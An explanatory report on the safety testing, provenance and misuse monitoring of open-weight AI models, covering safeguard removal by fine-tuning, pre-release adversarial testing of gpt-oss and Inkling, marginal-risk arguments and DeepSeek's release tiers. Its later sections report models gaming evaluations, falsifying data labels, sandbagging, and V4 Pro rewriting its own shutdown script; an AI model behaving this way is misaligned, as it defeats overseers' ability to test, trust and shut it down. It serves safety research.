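# Transparency in the safety testing, provenance and misuse monitoring of open-weight AI models

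## What changes when a model's weights are released?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run. Examples include the language models DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on computers that the developer or its business partners control, and people use them over a network. OECD's *AI openness*, which summarises a 2025 report for policymakers, estimates that more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) available commercially that year were open-weight.

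Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. During training, a program runs the model on huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The trained weights are stored in a very large file. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion weights. According to OpenAI's page for the model, *gpt-oss-120b*, it fits on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Anyone with the file and such a chip can run the model.

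Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. People use it to adapt a finished model to legal documents, for example, or to a language that the original handles badly, and developers use it to teach a model to decline dangerous requests. These trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can also train it to stop refusing. An added filter is a separate program, often a classifier (a model that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless), that sits between the user and the model and blocks what it flags.

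Neither added filters nor safety fine-tuning holds up well once a model's weights are public. In the 2025 overview *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, call added filters trivial to disable. They also report that a few dozen training examples and some minutes of computing can undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is more robust, because the model then has less harmful knowledge to exploit. UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found this more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning (training meant to remove safeguards) as defences added afterwards. However, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model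 Risk Management*, cite one attempt at such filtering, on gpt-oss, that proved ineffective.

People often call these models "open source", but the term overstates how open most of them are. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild the program. The equivalent for a model would include the training code and the training data, and most frontier releases leave both out, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. (Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models and so has a commercial interest in open release.) Without the training data, outsiders can run and change a model but can't check what it learned from.

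### From developer to user

Until August 2025, only OpenAI could decide who ran or changed gpt-oss-120b. The company then published the weights on Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use. In September 2025 the model's page there, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* (2025), showed about 3.6 million downloads in the previous month. It also listed 62 fine-tuned versions, 21 adapters (small sets of extra weights that attach to the original), 54 quantizations (copies that store each number less precisely to save memory) and two merges, which blend the weights of several models. Hugging Face can count downloads and remove the page, but neither it nor OpenAI can see what people do with their copies.

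The people who made those versions needed no further permission and little equipment. OpenAI says that one server of H100 chips is enough to fine-tune the model, and that a consumer computer is enough for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Modifiers can change anything in their own copy, but they see only their own use of it. The hub lists only the versions that people chose to publish there. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes models that pass from product to product under new names, without disclosure of their origin. The committees' report is a political document about Chinese models, but models from any country can be renamed and reused in this way.

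Many people use an open-weight model without handling its weights. They send requests to a hosted endpoint, a network address for a model run by a company known as the host, which may not be the developer. OpenRouter's listing *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* shows several companies offering the same model at different prices and speeds. OpenRouter forwards each request to one of them, depending on whether the customer prefers speed, a low price or a balance of the two. A host can read the requests it receives, add filters, compress the weights or substitute another version of the model. Users see the answers but have few direct ways to tell which of these things the host has done.

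Control over how a model is used depends largely on whether the user holds the weights. With a downloaded copy, requests stay on hardware that the user controls. Nobody monitors them centrally, and the user can choose not to run an added filter. Casper and colleagues point out that closed developers can check who their customers are, watch for misuse and enforce their rules because requests pass through an interface they control. The host of an open-weight model also has such an interface, so it can ban a customer, update the model quickly or shut the endpoint down. These measures affect only the host's own customers. Z.ai can guard its own service, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* observes, but someone whom Z.ai turns away can run the same weights elsewhere.

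Sources disagree about how many people could exploit this. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars. Both claims could be true, since removing refusals once is cheaper than running a very large model for months. But Tse and colleagues acknowledge that one group can strip the safeguards and share the result, which makes their argument less reassuring.

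### Why a release is permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI can't roll back. If a similar fault appeared in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but every existing copy would continue to work as before.

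UK AISI notes that taking down a model's official download still slows its spread, and a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. But a fix reaches only downstream developers who choose to install it, and someone who wants the faulty version has no reason to. Publishing weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. That is the main argument for staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step before publishing the weights.

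According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), one benefit of open weights is that no provider can change or retire a model that its users hold. A laboratory that wants to rerun an experiment in two years needs the model to be available and unchanged.

### What openness makes possible

The access that lets attackers remove a model's safeguards also lets outsiders check its developer's claims. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. Z.ai had also placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Open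 weights also help red teams, who try to make a model do harm before someone else does, because they can use the same tools as real attackers.

Some research can't be done through an endpoint. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, often requires access to its parameters. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. UK AISI also uses open weights in some of its transparency work.

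Privacy is the benefit of open weights that is hardest to reconcile with safety. A hospital or a defence ministry can run a model on its own premises and send nothing to the developer. This lack of monitoring is also what worries people about misuse, and it is hard to see how a rule could require monitoring without removing the privacy.

Open weights also spread power by letting small firms and countries without a leading laboratory build on these models, adapt them to neglected languages and depend less on a few companies. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner instead see a Chinese strategy to make foreign firms dependent by offering low prices and later introducing licences that require some large users to negotiate terms. Their worry applies more to future models than to existing ones, because a firm that already has the weights can keep running them.

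Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers remains unsettled. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach in 2026, and its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called this overstated, because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

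### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

All of this matters more as open-weight models get stronger. Their progress is usually measured by the number of months between an open-weight model and the first closed model to reach the same score. UK AISI measured this gap for hacking ability in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. It estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI found in a December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the gap had broadly held.

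CAISI made similar comparisons. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a public index of test scores to compare general ability. The research group Epoch AI keeps its own index and reports the findings in *Open-weight models*. The scores behind its cyber estimate are in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
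|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January | Frontier models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
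| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

The estimates differ partly because the lag depends on when it is measured. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at 64 days when its weights came out and 93 days by 3 December, only because a month had passed. The choice of test matters too. *How far behind are open models*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months where the test data are public and 8 to 10 months where they are private. One would expect this difference if test questions had leaked into training data, and the result of CAISI's private programming test fits this pattern too. UK AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance out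 of them. Some of Epoch AI's scores rest on only a few tests. A gap of three to seven months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, and the upper half of that range is the safer guess for long or unfamiliar tasks.

A lag of a few months between open and closed models can mean a large difference in ability. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning browser flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026, at 57%. Trailing models can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, already public but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. The lag is also relevant to marginal risk, the risk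 that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

### What outsiders can check

A developer or host can be open about how a model was tested, where it came from or how its use is monitored. Publishing the weights helps much more with some of these than with others.

Releasing a model's weights increases transparency most in testing. The public can read what the developer chooses to put in the model card, the document that describes how a model was made, how it was tested and what its limits are. Auditors with the weights can repeat the tests, or alter the model to find the worst it can do, without anyone's permission. The developer of a closed model decides who can test it this way. CAISI measured the full abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on versions with some safeguards switched off, which members of the public cannot obtain. Customers choosing between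 models mostly depend on what the developer, an auditor or a government body has published.

Origin matters most to customers, who may be buying a renamed derivative of another model, and to governments that want to know which models run inside banks or power grids. An auditor with the weights can compare them with those of known models, but a customer with only an endpoint largely has to trust what the host says about the model's origin. The training data usually stay hidden from both the public and auditors.

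Publishing a model's weights does almost nothing to make misuse monitoring more transparent. The host holds the records of who asked for what, and it can't publish them without exposing its customers. It can still tell customers what it flags and how long it keeps their requests, let auditors examine its methods in confidence, report serious cases to the authorities, and publish totals. When someone runs a downloaded copy at home, no host has records to disclose.

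## How is an open-weight model tested before release?

Developers can't recall published weights, so the best time to test a model is before release. A thorough programme has five steps. The developer decides which attackers to plan for, measures what the model could contribute to serious harm, checks that it refuses harmful requests, has outsiders test it, and then repeats the tests on a version without safeguards. Few developers do the last step. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models don't cover it, and that the field has no standard way of doing it.

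### Deciding whom to worry about

How much a model adds to an attack depends on who is attacking. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four tiers:

- Ordinary users don't touch the weights. They rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single server and publicly available fine-tuning tools.
- Professional teams have the engineers to retrain the whole model and build larger systems around it.
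- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

The tiers overlap because novices can download versions that a stronger team has already stripped of safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. So even a developer who worries mainly about novices has to test what a stronger team could make the model do.

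In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) writes that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes before testing starts: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The idea comes from medical trials, where researchers write down how they will analyse their data before collecting it. A developer who writes down these attributes in advance can't later choose the attacker who makes the results look best, and readers can tell whether two companies tested for the same thing.

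### Measuring dangerous capabilities

Nearly all the safety policies that large developers have published single out misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some developers also test for loss of control, which includes deception and sabotage by the model.

Zhang describes three main methods. Automated tests give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe it by hand. Uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Most published numbers for the two models discussed below come from automated tests.

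Testers can't ask a model to make a weapon and see whether it works, so they use questions as proxies for the steps where attackers tend to get stuck. One example is TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced with gpt-oss. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used and that aren't available online. For each question, they described the result of a particular mistake and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts answered some of the questions, and OpenAI set the threshold for models at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%.

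To test hacking ability, developers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into deliberately vulnerable software and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges are harder tests, in which the model has to chain several steps together to get through a simulated network.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's full abilities, and people disagree about what it proves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, treats poor results on hacking tests as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. Zhang notes that in the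 same month Anthropic said that, even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

### Testing refusals

Refusal tests send the model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. Some tests wrap the requests in a known jailbreak. Others include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

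OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability, at refusing a standard set of harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. It did better on a newer set of longer, more realistic conversations, which OpenAI introduced because its recent models had all scored close to full marks on the standard set. But gpt-oss-120b was worse than o4-mini at following the hosting company's standing instructions when a user's message contradicted them. This is a problem for companies that run the model, because such instructions are one way to restrict what customers can do with it.

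Refusal scores help predict how a model will respond to ordinary users and to customers of a host that runs it unaltered, but they are much less useful for predicting how it will respond to anyone who can fine-tune it.

### Bringing in outsiders

Outside experts can test the model themselves or review the developer's methods and results. OpenAI arranged both for gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the fine-tuned model and also reviewed the method, as did the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI says it asked outsiders for recommendations instead of having them repeat the adversarial fine-tuning because that work takes so many resources.

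Either way, the developer sets the terms. METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. Testers may also have little time. Apollo Research had three days with OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and could see the model's written reasoning on two of those days, according to its *A Science of Scheming*. Z.ai instead let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before widening access.

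### Testing with the safeguards removed

Testing a model as shipped gives a lower bound on what it can do. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and improved its biology skills, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Someone who downloads the weights can get much closer to the higher score. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger.

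Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to close this gap. Testers train the model to stop refusing and, in the more thorough studies, to get better at the dangerous task itself. Then they run the capability tests again. They also have to check the model's general ability, because tampering can damage it. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares how well safeguards resist tampering, counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. Without the second condition, some models look dangerous because they no longer refuse, even though their answers have become too poor to be of much practical help.

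Adversarial fine-tuning raises the lower bound on what attackers could extract from a model, by an amount that depends on the testers' skill and budget. A company that makes a half-hearted attempt will probably get a more reassuring result than one that spends a million dollars. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound, but "upper bound" is too strong, because another team with better data, more computing power or an idea that didn't occur to the testers might produce a more dangerous model.

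This also makes results hard to compare across companies. Casper and colleagues point out that outcomes vary with the settings and data testers choose, and that a safeguard can withstand one kind of tampering but not another.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss was the first major example of adversarial fine-tuning (which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning) before a release. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, because it judged the model far from a worrying level there.

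The study assumed an attacker who had expert knowledge, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This puts the attacker between the third and fourth tiers. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best training methods. METR notes that nobody asked it to consider actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

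OpenAI wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model would reach the level that its safety policy calls "High", and whether it would be more capable than models people could already download. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed o3, which it had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests.

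The table shows how the fine-tuned model did in biology. The expert baselines come from the study and the model card.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge (things known mainly to people in the field) | 80% | Not above | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
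| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published procedures) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench (finding errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio's four outside tests had similar results. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. OpenAI tested those two itself and found them competitive with the fine-tuned model.

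OpenAI ran these experiments on a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the model saved shortly before training ended. It says the checkpoint's abilities are similar to those of the released model, but the model card's results are for the released model, so the numbers don't match exactly. On tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point above o3, while o3 comes first in the model card, and Zhang puts o3's lead at 1.2 points. The margin of error on some of the tests is several points wide, so it would be unwise to read much into either ranking.

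In cybersecurity the extra training barely helped. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the fine-tuned model beat the original by less than the margin of error and scored below o3. None of the models got through a cyber range without hints. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might suit someone searching open-source code for flaws in private, but not someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

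The cyber result was reassuring mainly because the model was poor at agentic tasks. Open-weight models have since become much better at them, as GLM-5.3's browser attacks show.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the biological abilities already available but would not significantly advance them, which contributed to the decision to publish. That judgement is more cautious than it looks, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. It therefore probably underestimated what the other open-weight models could do, and gpt-oss still didn't perform much better than them.

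Wallace and colleagues also explain how they might have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and they gave the model only basic tools. They didn't add back the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

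The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked urgent. It added data and a new test on finding errors in laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and reported refusal rates more fully. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted, but METR counts eight in its own table and describes one more urgent item as partially addressed.

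On that item, METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, and so for separating safe models from dangerous ones. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how well the model did but can't check how close it came to the thresholds. METR also discloses that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, saying that drafts are confidential.

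The fine-tuned weights are private too. This is sensible, since publishing them would give attackers the finished model, but anyone who wants to check the scores would have to repeat the training.

### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines, an American company that sells a fine-tuning service, then did so in 2026 for Inkling, released on 15 July, and the smaller Inkling-Small, released on 30 July. Both models accept text, images and sound.

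Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three internal test suites. The first tested what the models know about CBRN and hacking, and whether they can use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered general misuse, including tasks in which the model operates tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages and in text, image and audio form. The company found both models in line with other open-weight models on all three suites.

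Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to its model Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous CBRN and hacking abilities. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. According to Thinking Machines, the organisations found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. It also said that, where they looked at safeguards, they found none meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

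The company also trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its CBRN and hacking tests. The variants offered no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. But the company doesn't specify the assumed attacker's budget, and it describes training the variants only to comply, without the additional training in biology and hacking that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. As described, the experiment therefore represents a weaker attacker than OpenAI's did.

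The safety scores Thinking Machines published all come from two public tests. StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists jailbreaks. FORTRESS has an adversarial part, where a high score means the model resists harmful requests, and a benign part, where a high score means it answers harmless ones. The figures below are from Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

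| Model | Weights | FORTRESS adversarial | FORTRESS benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
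| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

These models now get very similar scores on StrongREJECT. Their FORTRESS scores differ more, and they show why it matters to test harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Claude Fable 5 is the best at resisting harmful requests but has by far the lowest score on harmless ones. Inkling does well on both, and among the open-weight models in the two cards, only MiniMax M2.7 beats it on harmful requests.

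All these scores are for models with their refusals intact, and Thinking Machines says that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight release. It gives conclusions but no scores for the tests that bear more directly on the decision to publish, including those for CBRN and hacking, those by the four outside organisations and those on variants trained to comply. A developer can publish such scores without revealing how to repeat the training, as OpenAI did when it published charts of its equivalent results for gpt-oss. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the Inkling card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. Apollo Research's list of its assessments, which runs to October 2026, has no entry for Inkling.

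According to the cards, both models sometimes comply when a user presents a harmful topic as role-play or approaches it indirectly. Thinking Machines recommends that companies using the models add their own filters.

### What pre-release tests miss

Some models can tell when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this awareness increasingly undermines tests that look only at a model's answers. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

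A model can also deliberately underperform on capability tests. In 2025 Apollo found evidence that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was doing so. Claude is a closed model, but there is no obvious reason why open-weight models should be different, and in October 2026 Apollo reported that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons about how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour. Outsiders can at least examine an open-weight model's internals for signs of this.

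A developer can test a model only with the tools that exist at the time, but people who download the weights can later connect them to better search engines, agent software or specialised hacking programs. Such tools also weaken one of the more durable safeguards, removing dangerous texts from the training data. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. Nobody has yet measured how well such a model would do on complicated real-world tasks, where knowing what to look for is part of the skill.

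Adversarial fine-tuning tests only one way of changing a model. Merging it with another model, compressing it, cutting parts out of it or training a smaller model on its answers can also reduce safety. Casper and colleagues found that research on resistance to tampering has focused on fine-tuning and largely neglected these other methods. Developers can't test every possible merge before release, because people will merge the model with some that don't exist yet.

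Releasing an open-weight model can also put other companies' models at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. This is easier than probing the closed model directly, because no provider is monitoring them. Tests that measure only the open-weight model's own capabilities would not detect this risk.

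Safeguards can also weaken without an attack. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used data weakened a model's refusals, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point about well-meaning users. A company might fine-tune a model on its customer-service records without noticing that the model had become more willing to help with harmful requests. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any significant change to a model's training, tools or form of release. The original developer can retest its own versions but can only ask others to test theirs, as Thinking Machines does when it advises companies to run their own safety tests before deploying Inkling.

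## How do developers decide whether to release the weights?

A developer who has tested a model still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and compared with what, before releasing the weights. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both judged their open-weight models mainly by marginal risk, meaning how much each release would add to existing dangers. Two sets of rules from China published in late 2026 combine this comparison with fixed limits.

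### The argument from marginal risk

For a new model, the argument goes like this:

1. People who want to do harm can already download capable models, strip their safeguards and run them unobserved.
2. The new model, with its own safeguards removed, would not help them much more than those models do.
3. If the developer withheld it, they would use an existing model and do about as much harm.
4. Publishing it therefore adds little harm, and the benefits of openness come on top.

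Thinking Machines reasoned this way about Inkling, adding that defenders already have to cope with models at or above its level.

The second step is the hardest to establish, partly because developers have to choose what to compare the model with. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing it with both existing tools and closed models, and note that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. But a downloadable model that only matches a closed one in ability can add a lot of risk, because people can use it without a provider monitoring them.

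Thinking Machines says it is important, but not sufficient, that a model doesn't extend the range of dangerous things AI can do. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. Lower running costs could have a similar effect, since a model that costs half as much to run could be used by new attackers even if it scored no higher on capability tests.

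A small gain on a test of single steps can also mean a large gain in practice. An attack on one of the simulated networks that UK AISI uses takes 32 steps. If a model completes each step of an attack that long 95% of the time and can't retry, it finishes the whole attack about 19% of the time (0.95^32). If its success rate per step rises by three percentage points, to 98%, it finishes about 52% of the time, nearly three times as often.

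### How small steps add up

Even if every comparison is accurate, the argument has a gap, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. For example, if the strongest downloadable model solves 20% of the tasks in a test of dangerous ability and developers treat a gain of up to 3 points as negligible, they could release a model that solves 23%, and the next model would then be compared with that one.

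| Release | Score | Gain over the strongest downloadable model | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | – | – |
| 1st | 23% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2nd | 26% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 5th | 35% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 10th | 50% | 3 points | 30 points |

The rule does not limit the total. Five developers who each publish two models a year would raise it from 20% to 50% in a year, and each developer could truthfully say that each of its releases had added almost nothing.

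One response is to add a red line, a level of danger that developers treat as unacceptable regardless of what other models are available. A red line at 40% would stop the seventh release in the example, which would score 41%. The red line only works if all the leading developers respect it. Once one of them publishes a model that scores 41%, the others can again argue that withholding theirs would achieve little. Tse and colleagues cite a United Nations scientific panel that considers shared, standardised thresholds urgent.

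Another reply, recommended by Tse and colleagues, is for developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend has shifted the right threshold for release. This would catch a slow increase that comparisons with last month's best model miss. But much of the increase comes from competitors' releases, so a company that reviews only its own models will underestimate it.

Marginal risk is still a useful measure. If a model is weaker and no easier to misuse than several that people can already download, blocking its release would deprive users of some benefit and barely hinder an attacker. This argument is weakest for the most advanced models, because they set the baseline against which others are compared.

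### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a report for the technology site Zhidx, describes a 12-page document that covers both downloadable weights and DeepSeek's hosted services. The company approves the two separately, so it can offer a model on its website without publishing the weights.

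DeepSeek assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving large groups of people or important decision-makers), and loss of control (people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model). For each risk, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Finding that a model doesn't tend to cause harm is less reassuring when its weights are open, because someone who downloads it can train it to behave differently.

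DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models. It assigns a separate tier in each area because a model with a mediocre overall ranking may still be among the most dangerous in one area.

| Tier | Level in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
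| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; considering a staged release; approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing an internally documented safety margin; committee approval |

DeepSeek's red lines draw on a general framework for frontier AI by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The safety margin is the distance between the risk that remains after all precautions and the nearest red line. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't release the model.

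TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek must also test every open-weight candidate without service-level safeguards, the filters that run on its own servers and don't come with a download. Concordia AI tested a version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at the company's request and published the results on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off.

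However, switching off filters is a weaker test than adversarial fine-tuning, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Press accounts of the policy don't mention training a model to comply with harmful requests, which OpenAI did to test gpt-oss.

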